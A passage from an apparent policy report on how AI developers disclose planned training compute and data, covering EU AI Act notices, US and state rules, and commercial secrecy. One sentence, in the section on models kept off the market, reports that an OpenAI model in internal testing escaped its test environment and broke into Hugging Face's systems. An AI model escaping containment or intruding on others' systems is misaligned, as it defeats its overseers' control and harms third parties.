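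The centre's ordinary application form is more specific about memory and storage than either of the programmes above. CSCS's *Production Proposal Template 2024* asks for the number of nodes, the length of a typical job, the memory it needs per node, the size of the largest file, and the maximum number and total size of files on the temporary disks at any one time. A completed form for a large training run would provide most of the memory and storage details that companies don't disclose.

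No such form for Apertus appears to be public. The model came out of the Swiss AI Initiative, a national programme that shares more than 10 million GPU-hours on Alps among many projects. The chips in Alps are of the same generation as the H100, so at 30 to 50 per cent of peak speed the final run would have taken 3.5 million to 6 million GPU-hours. This is well below the programme's total, but we can't tell from it whether the Apertus team forecast its needs accurately, because the total also covered other work.

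BLOOM has a public budget for the final run, though it appeared late and conflicts with one official figure. For Apertus, outsiders can calculate the compute from the size of the model and its data, but they have nothing to compare the result with.

### How particle physicists do it

The four large experiments at the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, forecast their computing needs publicly. Every year, they submit requests for processors, disk and tape. The Computing Resources Scrutiny Group compares these requests with each experiment's past use and reports to the funding agencies, which then pledge what they can provide. Storage gets as much attention as computing, because the experiments have to keep their data for decades.

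The experiments also publish projections for many years ahead. Around 2017, CERN's planners expected an upgraded collider, then due to start in 2026, to need 50 to 100 times their computing capacity at the time, and storage measured in exabytes (millions of terabytes). Steady budgets would not have paid for this. The experiments responded by speeding up their software and designing much smaller data formats, and their later projections were considerably lower. The upgraded collider is now due to start in 2030, so nobody can yet compare the projections with actual use.

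A forecast like that can be useful even if it proves wrong. It gave physicists about a decade's notice of a shortage, and they changed their plans. It also concerned a machine whose schedule was public anyway. An AI developer's forecast covers months rather than years, so others could do much less with it.

### What makes this openness possible

Public projects disclose their needs mainly because they cannot get the machines otherwise. According to GENCI, France's national computing centres handled 2,117 applications in 2024 for a total of 140 million GPU-hours, with 11 specialist committees covering the different fields. Dividing shared machines among that many users requires knowing what each of them wants. A company that owns its chips does not have to apply to such a committee, and one that rents them only has to tell its supplier how many it wants and for how long.

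Time on EuroHPC's publicly funded machines is free under these calls, but EuroHPC JU generally expects users to acknowledge the support, take part in public events and submit a report afterwards. Commercial developers have duties to their investors, but these seldom require them to disclose what a single training run needs.

The third condition is that there is little commercial competition. BigScience planned to give its model away, so it lost nothing obvious when outsiders learned the model's size. Companies that compete closely with each other may lose more from such disclosure.

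Some companies do accept publicity in return for computing time. CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced* reports that four start-ups shared 8 million GPU-hours on LUMI and Leonardo, along with €1 million in prize money. A fifth, the Spanish company Multiverse Computing, received 800,000 hours on MareNostrum 5 to train a language model from scratch. These details were public when the competition's results came out. But the four shares average 2 million GPU-hours, about a fifteenth of what Llama 3.1 405B took, and a start-up that needs free computing time has a strong reason to accept the terms, while the largest developers can pay for their own.

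## What must governments be told before a run?

A company that trains on its own chips does not need a committee's approval, so a government learns about its plans in advance only if a law requires notice or the company volunteers it. The European Union has such a law in force. The US government proposed a similar rule in 2024 but never adopted it, and US state laws mostly cover models that are ready for release.

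### The European notice

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. It places the heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", the most advanced models, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must then notify the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises these models.

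Under *Article 52*, the European Commission's page with the Act's text as amended in July 2026, a developer must send the notice without delay, and at most two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The timing therefore depends on when a developer can be said to know. According to one of the Act's recitals, the introductory passages that explain its purpose, developers plan their training and set aside the compute beforehand, so they can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold.

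The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that developers should estimate a model's total training compute before they start the large pre-training run. If the estimate is above the notification threshold, they should notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is below, they should keep checking their actual and expected compute use against the threshold, during training and afterwards. The Commission treats any later training by the same developer as part of the same model, so a model that starts below the threshold can cross it months later through reinforcement learning.

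The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. A developer could argue that it does not know the total compute until a run is well advanced, because it may stop early or the run may fail. That would be risky, because the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on its own interpretation.

Article 52 asks only for the information needed to show that the model meets the requirement, which a developer might read as a simple yes. The guidelines ask for two things:

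- The estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵.
- A description of how the developer made the estimate, including any approximations.

This is far more exact than anything outsiders can work out for a closed model. But a standard notice need not include the number of chips, the amount of text, the memory and storage, or the dates of the run. Safety institutes planning their tests, as Belfield suggested, would find the end date more useful than the compute.

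The two-week limit is also longer than the largest sites now need to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. At 35 per cent of peak speed, a tenth of Colossus 2 would take a little over two days. If a developer settled its plans just before such a run and took the full two weeks to give notice, the run would already have ended. The problem is smaller for the largest models, whose runs take months. Llama 3.1 405B would have taken 78 days on the chips Meta used, so a notice sent two weeks after the start would still have come in the first fifth of the run.

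### What goes into the total

As a general rule, the Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's abilities. Its guidelines give examples of what to include and what to leave out.

| Compute used for | Counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merges into the new one | Yes |
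| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Experiments that help only by teaching the staff something | No |
| Testing and safety evaluation | No |
| Training a larger model that the new model learns to imitate | No |
| Training separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Whether a developer has to notify the Commission can depend on how synthetic data is counted. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute for all 100 counts. Suppose that training on the selected text takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the threshold, that all of the text is synthetic, and that the model generating it is the same size as the one in training. Generating ten times as much text as the developer keeps takes another 10²⁵ FLOP, under the rule of 2 operations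 per active parameter for each token generated and 6 for each token trained on. The total is 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the developer has to notify the Commission.

The compute used to generate synthetic text does not count towards a developer's total if the text is public. The Commission's reason is that developers may be unable to tell public synthetic text from other text on the internet. The rule seems to let a developer reduce its total by publishing its own synthetic data, although the guidelines do not specify how early it would have to publish.

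A notice under the European rules describes one model and gives the Commission little idea of the size of the training programme behind it. Final runs usually seem to take a minority of the compute that a company uses for research. Some of the rest, such as compute used to generate private synthetic data, would count under the rules, but failed experiments and exploratory research would not.

The exclusion of parent models matters for distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. The small model can gain much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the training compute. The larger model needs its own notice if it is also on the European market, but if the developer keeps it for internal use, the compute that contributed most to the small model's ability may not appear in any notice.

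The Commission's rule ignores repeated calculations, so the speed it implies is close to the lower of the two that BLOOM's developers gave for the same chips. A developer that estimates its compute from chip-hours would have to subtract the repeated calculations, because chip-hours include the time spent on them.

Developers may estimate training compute by any method they judge accurate to within 30 per cent. They should record their assumptions, but they do not have to measure anything. If Meta had reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B under this rule, the true figure could have been anywhere between about 2.7 × 10²⁵ and 4.9 × 10²⁵. The margin matters most near the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer that estimates 8 × 10²⁴ has no duty to notify yet, although the true total could be slightly above the threshold.

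Companies that modify someone else's model may also have to give notice. The European Commission treats them as the developer of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers seldom document the original figure fully. If a company can neither know nor estimate it, the Commission's guidelines substitute a third of the legal threshold, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

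### When a developer disputes the label

When a developer notifies the Commission, it can also argue that its model does not belong among the most advanced. The Commission asks for a fuller forecast only in this part of the procedure. The developer should provide what it knows about the model's abilities, including predicted test scores, such as those Meta worked out for Llama 3 from small runs.

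The Commission also strongly advises developers that dispute the label to describe the model's design, its number of parameters, the number of training examples, and how they processed the data and trained the model. With the number of parameters and tokens, officials could check the compute figure using the usual formula and estimate memory and storage. A developer that accepts the label need not include any of this in its notice. The Commission may therefore receive more detail in advance about borderline models than about the largest ones, whose developers have little basis for disputing the label.

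Sending arguments does not suspend the developer's duties. If the Commission accepts them, the developer is free of the extra obligations from the day it learns of the decision. The developer has to notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. Safety measures do not count as an argument, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the underlying risks.

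### Confidentiality, fines and the missing count

Developers file their notices through EU SEND, a secure system that the European Commission says keeps submissions confidential. The Act also requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, intellectual property and public security when handling the information it collects. Rivals and the public therefore cannot expect to see the FLOP figure.

The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025. Developers that already had a model above the threshold in training on that date had to notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission had no enforcement powers until 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can now fine a developer that fails to notify up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and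 can still place the model in the systemic-risk group.

Fines are unlikely to be the usual response. The AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The office can demand information, test a model itself and, in serious cases, require a developer to withdraw the model. It has been receiving information from developers since 2025, according to the same page, which does not give the number of notices.

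No reliable count of models above the threshold appears to be public. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. A complete list would give outsiders only a minimum number of models above the threshold, because some may have lost the systemic-risk classification after a successful challenge. It would not show the models' compute or the date of any notice. The closest thing to a forecast is from April, when Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that developers were expected to take tens of models past the threshold in the following months.

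Besides the notice, developers must keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model's design, training process, data, compute and energy use, and give it to the AI Office on request. Officials could use it to fill most of the gaps in a notice, but the rule does not require them to ask for it before the run. The documentation also describes what a developer used, and has no separate heading for memory or storage. Developers of freely available open models are exempt from this requirement unless their models carry systemic risk.

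### Models that never reach the market

Huijts, a competition lawyer, argues in the commentary *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that internal research models and testing before release fall largely outside the European Act. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and it defines a "provider" as someone who puts a model on the market. This limit on the European duty matters more as companies use their best models internally.

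*EU Issues First Information Requests for General-Purpose AI Models, Focusing on Systemic Risk* (2026), an article by the legal writer Zhang Ying on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, argues that the EU AI Act has a structural gap because it was written with finished products in mind. The article follows an incident in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model was in internal testing, and OpenAI had no plan to release it.

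The Commission's interpretation narrows the gap in two ways. The guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run, so a developer that intends to sell the model cannot wait until launch to send its notice. The Commission also counts a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. A large private model used to write training data for a company's commercial models might qualify on that ground, but the guidelines do not settle the case, and a developer would have reason to contest it.

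A company probably does not need to give notice of a model it trains only for its own research, whatever the model's size. If the company decides halfway through the run to release the model, the Commission could learn of the run only then.

### The public summary of training content

European law also requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training data. This summary is due at a different time and has a different purpose, which is to help copyright holders find out whether a developer may have used their work. The duty covers open models and models far below 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission published a template for the summary on 24 July 2025, six days after the guidelines, as the law firm Paul Weiss noted.

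The template covers types of source, such as public datasets, licensed material, web pages, user data and synthetic data. For web pages, large developers list the internet domains from which they took the most text. They give the total amount of data only in broad bands, which for text are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion.

These bands reveal very little about the data needs of a large run. K2-Horizon's largest model, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V4 would all fall in the top band, although DeepSeek-V4 trained on more than twice as much text as either of the others. Chinchilla, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, would share the middle band with models trained on a thousandth as much text. An outsider who saw the top band ticked could conclude only that the text takes up at least 40 terabytes, at 4 bytes per token.

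| | Notice to the Commission | Summary of training content |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must provide it** | Developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Developers of all general-purpose models |
| **When** | Within two weeks of knowing, often before the run | By the time the model goes on the market |
| **Audience** | The Commission only | Everyone |
| **Compute** | Two significant figures | None |
| **Data** | None, unless the developer disputes the label | Sources, and size in three broad bands |
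| **Memory and storage** | None | None |

Some developers have been slow to publish their summaries. In late August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under its new powers. More than 30 went to companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor joined informal talks with the office, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. More companies probably lack a summary, because the office did not send these requests to those already in talks. The Apertus team, by contrast, posted its summary with the model.

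The AI Office sent a separate set of requests to developers of advanced models, covering safety, security, outside testing and monitoring. Mätzler, whose firm represents some of these developers, adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they received extra questions about their systemic-risk duties. Neither account mentions a developer that failed to notify the Commission of a run. Developers may be complying, or the office may only have started with missing summaries, which anyone can spot. A missing notice may leave no public trace until somebody estimates the model's compute.

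### A threshold under review

The threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP was still in force at the end of 2026, but the Commission has been considering a change for more than a year. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that the Commission planned to brief member states on an update that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, also supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

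In February 2026 the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarised an internal note. The Commission had moved measures on energy reporting, among other items, down the list. Bertuzzi found that by April it had still not committed to an update. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review". The July 2026 amendments to the Act did not change the two-week notice, and the Commission does not appear to have revised its guidelines.

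With a higher threshold, governments would receive fewer notices and no advance figure for the models that fell below it. At 10²⁶ FLOP, Llama 3.1 405B would no longer require a notice. The section on proposals covers whether compute is the right trigger.

The Commission is also looking at forecasts covering more than a single run. Companies that signed its voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out ways to meet the Act's duties, meet regularly in a taskforce. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports a proposal that these companies estimate when their future models may exceed the highest level of risk reached by any of their existing models. The Commission is considering combining forecasts from across the industry, including trends in compute capacity and data availability.

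Combined forecasts would be easier to share than individual notices because no company's plans would stand out, but they would be less useful to anyone preparing for a particular model. Nothing reported so far would require a company to forecast the memory or storage for a run.

### The American rule that never took effect

The United States came closer than the EU to a system based on companies' plans. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, the most powerful AI models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defence. The reporting threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

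Under the order, companies would also have to report the location and total computing power of their large computing clusters. This would have let a government compare a company's training plans with the clusters it owned, which the European notice does not allow.

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a detailed rule. It would have worked as follows:

1. Every quarter, an American company would check whether it had carried out either of two activities, or planned to within six months. One was a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. The other was acquiring or building a cluster with a peak speed above 10²⁰ FLOP per second and very fast links between its chips.
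2. If so, it would notify the Bureau.
3. The Bureau would send questions about the company's training plans, its protection of the model against theft, who owned the parameters, and the results of safety tests.
4. The company would have 30 days to answer.

A cluster at that limit would have held about 100,000 H100 chips, measured by peak 16-bit speed. Running at 35 per cent of its peak, it would take about 33 days to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The Bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies would pass either threshold. Many more sites would qualify today. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 alone has about 15 times the computing power set by the limit.

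| | EU notice | Commerce proposal |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold for a run** | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| **Timing** | Within two weeks of knowing | Every quarter, looking six months ahead |
| **Clusters** | Not covered | Covered above 10²⁰ FLOP per second |
| **Models for internal use** | Mostly outside the rule | Covered |
| **Further detail** | On request | Set questions after each notice |
| **Status** | In force | Never adopted |

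The six-month horizon is the most important difference for anyone who wants to prepare. Officials could have heard about a run six months ahead under the American rule, whereas the European notice could come a few days before the run or a few days into it. In fast-changing projects, those early reports would probably have needed frequent correction. The roadmap for Grok 5 was wrong within weeks, and a company might have reported plans that it later dropped.

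The Bureau would not necessarily have learned how much data, memory or storage a run needed, though it could have asked, because its questions would have covered training activities in general. Its emphasis on theft and safety tests suggests that it was more interested in what a model might do, and who could get hold of it, than in resources for their own sake.

In January 2024 the department proposed another rule based on the order, which would have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models that could assist cyberattacks. However, a cloud company may not know what a customer is training. The department did not adopt this rule either.

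President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, while the reporting rule was still a proposal. The department could in principle have finished the rule under the Defense Production Act, which remained in force, but no final version followed. Trump's order of June 2026 asks developers for voluntary access to their models before release. A model ready for government testing has normally finished its final training run, so this access is not advance disclosure of what the run needs.

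### What the American states require

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial changes. The law also covers a developer that has started training such a model or intends to use enough compute to pass the threshold, so it can apply to a company before the run is over.

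The company then has to disclose little about its resources. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report with facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The report doesn't have to include compute, parameters, memory or storage. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of risks from using models internally. A summary could show that a powerful unreleased model exists, but it doesn't have to include the compute used to develop it.

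A different California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post a description of their training datasets when they make a system available. The description must include the approximate number of data points, which developers may give as a general range. Like the European summary, this requirement applies after training. xAI has challenged the law in court.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows SB 53 and takes effect in January 2027. It sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting serious safety incidents and creates a supervisory office in the state's financial regulator. It does not require developers to forecast the resources for a run or announce its start.

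Illinois's SB 315 is slightly broader in scope. Zhang notes in Huxiu that development, as well as deployment, can bring a company under the law. The main disclosure duties still begin at deployment, as in California. According to Zhang, state laws reach the training stage only indirectly, through assessments of internal use and yearly audits by outside firms. An auditor might see a developer's compute records, but only after much of the work was complete.

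The FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act were pending in Congress in early December 2026. The SAFE AI Act was still a draft, and Anthropic had also drafted a bill. Until Congress passes one of these bills or the federal government issues a new rule, developers have no general duty to notify it of a planned run.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, does not require a separate notice before training begins. A government decree applies the Act's strictest safety duties to systems whose total training compute reaches 10²⁶ FLOP, so developers have to work out that figure to know whether they are covered. Covered developers must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and submit the results to the science ministry.

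China's rules focus more on data. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI services, developers of public-facing services that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Officials inspecting a service can also require an explanation of the sources, size and type of its training data and the rules for labelling it. Regulators can therefore learn the exact amount of text, which the European summary gives only as a range. But the measures set no compute threshold for planned runs, and because they apply to services for the public, inspections would normally come after the model had been trained.

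## What commercial reasons are there for secrecy, and how strong are they?

The law lets developers withhold most details of a training run, and the largest have withheld nearly all of them since 2023. That March, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. It cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Three years earlier, the company had published GPT-3's number of parameters and mix of training data.

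Two years later, Anthropic defended the same practice on commercial grounds alone. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which records Anthropic's answers for the 2025 transparency index, repeats one sentence for eight of the nine compute indicators and for data size and model cost. The sentence states that the information is proprietary and that Anthropic withholds it "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". The index's researchers compiled much of the record, but the sentence probably came from Anthropic, because some nearby answers argue in the first person for a better score. Anthropic gave a security reason for withholding its organisation chart, but not for withholding compute information. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists the same items as "Not disclosed", with no reason.

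### What a rival could work out

A compute forecast can reveal a good deal about a developer's costs and plans. In a hypothetical example, a developer plans a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 35 per cent of that peak, the chips together complete 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so the run takes about 66 days. That is 159 million GPU-hours, which cost about $320 million at $2 each.

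How much a rival learns depends on which of these numbers the developer publishes.

| Published before the run | What a rival can work out | What the rival still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| "Above 10²⁵ FLOP" | At least 8 million GPU-hours, or $16 million | The real size of the run |
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | About 159 million GPU-hours, or $320 million | The length, which is 132 days on 50,000 chips but 33 days on 200,000 |
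| The same, plus 100,000 chips | About 66 days of training | When it starts |
| The same, plus a start on 1 March | Pre-training ends around 6 May | How long post-training and testing will take |

A total in FLOP therefore reveals the approximate cost but not the date. If the chips reached 25 to 45 per cent of their peak performance and cost $1.50 to $3 an hour, the bill could be anywhere from $185 million to $670 million. That figure would leave out experiments and other research, which took most of the research compute budget at all three companies that Epoch AI studied.

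A rival could also use its own scaling curves to estimate the new model's ability from the figure of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimate would be more accurate for the base model than for the finished product, because reinforcement learning adds ability that pre-training curves do not predict.

Rivals can learn more from the size of a training dataset when they also know the compute used. If the developer in the example also announced 26 trillion tokens, a rival could use the usual formula to calculate that the model had about 1.3 trillion active parameters. The rival could then estimate the cost of running the model for customers and perhaps set its own prices accordingly.

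This kind of arithmetic may explain why Anthropic withholds even its water use. In a sample answer the index gives companies, a developer calculates its energy use from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then its water use from the energy. A rival could work backwards from the sample's 20 million litres of water to about 11,000 megawatt-hours, and then to 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within 20 per cent of the starting figure.

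The harm from disclosure depends on what a rival can do with the information in time. In 66 days, a rival can bring a launch forward, cut a price or move chips from one model to another, but it cannot build a data centre. A few weeks could matter when several companies release comparable models each year.

There is little evidence of how much companies would lose by disclosing these figures. Musk's April 2026 list of Grok models is a poor test because its dates were so unreliable that rivals had little to act on. Some companies evidently think the publicity is worth the risk, at least when they choose what to publish.

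### Training data and copyright

Developers have a stronger reason to hide their data sources than their data size. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), part of a lawsuit described below, gives the example of legal text. Most developers would think of using court websites, but one that also found less obvious collections might train a better legal model. If it named those collections, its rivals could get them too. xAI argues that disclosing its data-cleaning methods would also help rivals, because the methods reveal what it thinks improves a model.

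The filing also claims that the amount of data is a secret, because rivals could compare it with their own and look for gaps. This is less convincing, since a total of 26 trillion tokens does not identify any source, and most developers of downloadable models already publish their totals.

Naming sources can also lead to lawsuits. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle Bartz v. Anthropic, which authors brought over its use of their books. A developer might fear such claims even if it thinks its training was lawful, since defending against them is expensive. But this is a weak reason for the public to accept secrecy, because authors are entitled to find out about any infringement. It is also no reason to withhold a forecast of compute, memory or storage, which would not show whose work a developer had used.

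### xAI's challenge to California

California's training-data law, AB 2013, has become the main legal test of trade-secret claims about training data. It requires developers to post summaries of the data used to train systems released since January 2022, covering 12 topics that include sources, size and cleaning methods. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. xAI sued three days earlier and the next day posted a brief summary, which it says reveals no trade secrets.

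The company makes three arguments under the US Constitution:

- **Property.** The government may not take private property without paying for it, and the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property. Publication destroys a secret, and California offers no compensation.
- **Free speech.** The law forces xAI to speak about how it builds its models, so California should have to pass the strictest test, which few laws survive.
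- **Vagueness.** The law does not define a "dataset" or explain how detailed a "high-level summary" must be.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets. But xAI had written mostly about the industry in general, and had not alleged that its own datasets were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way. It had also acknowledged that many companies' datasets overlap.

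The free-speech claim came closest to succeeding. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, meaning information that helps people decide whether to use a product, and applied an intermediate test that requires California to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. He rejected xAI's argument that consumers could not use the information, but there was too little evidence to settle whether the law went too far. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that he wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", but a company needs to show that it will probably win before a court suspends a law in this way.

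As for vagueness, Bernal noted that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint with no apparent difficulty.

xAI appealed. At a hearing on 18 November, the three appeal judges seemed sceptical of its case and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. California did not have an entirely easy time either. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked its lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, recounts. The court had not ruled by 28 November. Bernal has paused the main case in the meantime, and the duty to publish remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so a ruling may still leave the larger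 questions open.

Other developers' conduct weakens the claim that the law destroys valuable secrets. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries without suing. OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into a few broad categories, such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data. If California accepts summaries like that, complying burdens developers very little, but readers do not learn much either.

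AB 2013 does not cover compute, memory or storage, and it applies when a system is released. The case still matters for forecasts because, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, a broad free speech ruling could threaten nearly any disclosure law, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A ruling on property would probably affect fewer laws.

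A developer challenging a law on compute forecasts might identify its secret more easily than xAI did, because a forecast is a specific number that the company has kept to itself. But its property claim could be weaker. Sokhansanj explains that such claims depend partly on whether the owner could reasonably expect confidentiality when it developed the information. AB 2013 covers models built before the law existed, whereas a rule for future runs would warn companies before they made their plans. Laws can also avoid much of the problem by letting companies remove trade secrets from what they publish, as SB 53 does.

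### Suppliers and investors

A buyer that needs a particular quantity by a particular date has little bargaining power. If the developer in the invented example had to rent its 100,000 chips and the supplier knew when the run had to start, the supplier could hold out for a higher price. A 10 per cent increase would cost the developer about $32 million. Sellers of memory and electricity could also hold out for higher prices, especially during a shortage.

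This objection is stronger for a forecast made two years ahead than for one made just before a run. Developers usually arrange capacity long before they train on it, so they have settled most prices by the time a run is about to start. Leases that can be ended on short notice, such as Anthropic's with SpaceX, are an exception, because a landlord who knew that a tenant was about to start a long run could threaten to end the lease when the tenant most needed the capacity.

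The main suppliers also have to know how much a buyer wants, even if the public doesn't. Publication mainly helps suppliers further up the chain, such as a memory maker that sells to the chip company rather than to the developer. Developers regularly announce far larger purchases when it suits them. The market probably learned more about demand from OpenAI's public target for its memory suppliers than it would from a forecast for one run.

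Announcing compute in advance can also cause problems with investors. Suppose the developer announced 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP but stopped at 1.2 × 10²⁶ because the model had nearly stopped improving. Some shareholders would see a failed run, even if stopping was the right decision. Managers might then continue a wasteful run to match the announcement, or publish an inflated forecast that they could not exceed. The risk is greater now that SpaceX and Anthropic sell shares to the public. US law protects some forecasts from lawsuits if companies label them clearly and explain what could go wrong, but it does not protect statements made in an initial public offering in this way.

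Publishing a range would reduce the embarrassment of missing a target, and companies already survive missed targets for capacity and release dates. Confidential reporting largely removes the problem, as long as shareholders never see the figure. If a company publishes a figure only after the run, it has no announced target to miss, although a high cost could still disappoint investors.

### Which replies work before the run

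Supporters of disclosure have several general replies to these objections. They work better for figures published afterwards than for forecasts.

| Reply | After the run | Before the run |
|---|---|---|
| Developers already have the information | Yes | Yes, though plans may change |
| Outsiders can estimate it anyway | Partly, and best for well-documented models | Hardly at all |
| IBM and Writer publish their compute | Partly, because their models are small | No, because they published afterwards |
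| A rule for everyone is fair to each company | Yes, if it covers all rivals and officials can check it | Less so, because runs start at different times |

The first reply only answers complaints about paperwork. Belfield notes that developers already know when, where and how they will train, and that writing it down would cost a small fraction of what the run costs. But already having information is not a reason to publish it, as with a company's list of customers.

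Outsiders base their estimates on evidence that mostly appears with the model, such as its parameters, its test scores or a technical report. Before a run, they have little more than the capacity of a site, which is a poor guide to the size of a run. Even after the model is released, rivals can learn something new from an official figure. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek's R1 was more than three times the company's own figure, so competitors learned that the training had been cheaper than it looked.

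IBM and Writer publish their compute and remain in business, but they train fairly small models and sell mainly to businesses, which may value detailed documentation. Their example does not show that OpenAI could publish its compute without losing anything. AI21 Labs, which also sells to businesses, stopped publishing its compute in 2025.

The best reply to these commercial objections is to require disclosure from every company, so that each gets its rivals' figures in return for its own. The leading developer would still have more to reveal than those trying to catch up. Foreign companies outside the rule would also benefit, because they would see the figures without disclosing their own. California and the European Union reduce this second problem by covering anyone who offers a model in their market.

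Companies also need to trust that their rivals' disclosures are truthful. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, argue that outsiders would find it extremely hard to check a training-data summary by studying the finished model, because a model can memorise text without reproducing it. A company that reports honestly could therefore reveal more to its rivals than it learns from those that don't. Compute figures should be easier to check, at least for officials who can compare them with chip records and electricity bills.

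Even if every developer had to publish forecasts and did so honestly, the one that planned its run first would have to reveal its plans first, and a rival could respond before announcing anything itself. Fixed reporting dates would help, as would delaying publication until the run had finished. A developer whose forecast turns out to be wrong can say that its plans changed, which is often true.

Most of the commercial objections are therefore much stronger against publishing a forecast than against reporting it privately. Sixteen AI companies accepted a version of this distinction when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024. They promised to be open about how they assess risks, except where this would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". In those cases, they promised to still share more detail with trusted bodies such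 as their home governments.

### Why rivals cannot simply tell each other

Competition law makes it risky for developers to exchange forecasts privately so that nobody is surprised by a rival's training run. It generally forbids rivals to agree on prices or output, and it can also apply when they exchange sensitive information that makes a formal agreement unnecessary.

If two developers told each other that their next runs would start in June and September, the first would know that it could slow down, and the second could put off a price cut until the new model was due. Customers might wait longer or pay more, even though the companies had made no agreement. Belfield notes that competition policy sometimes treats cost structures and release dates as sensitive, and a compute forecast with dates would reveal something about both. Old figures are usually less of a concern because they reveal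 less about what a rival will do next.

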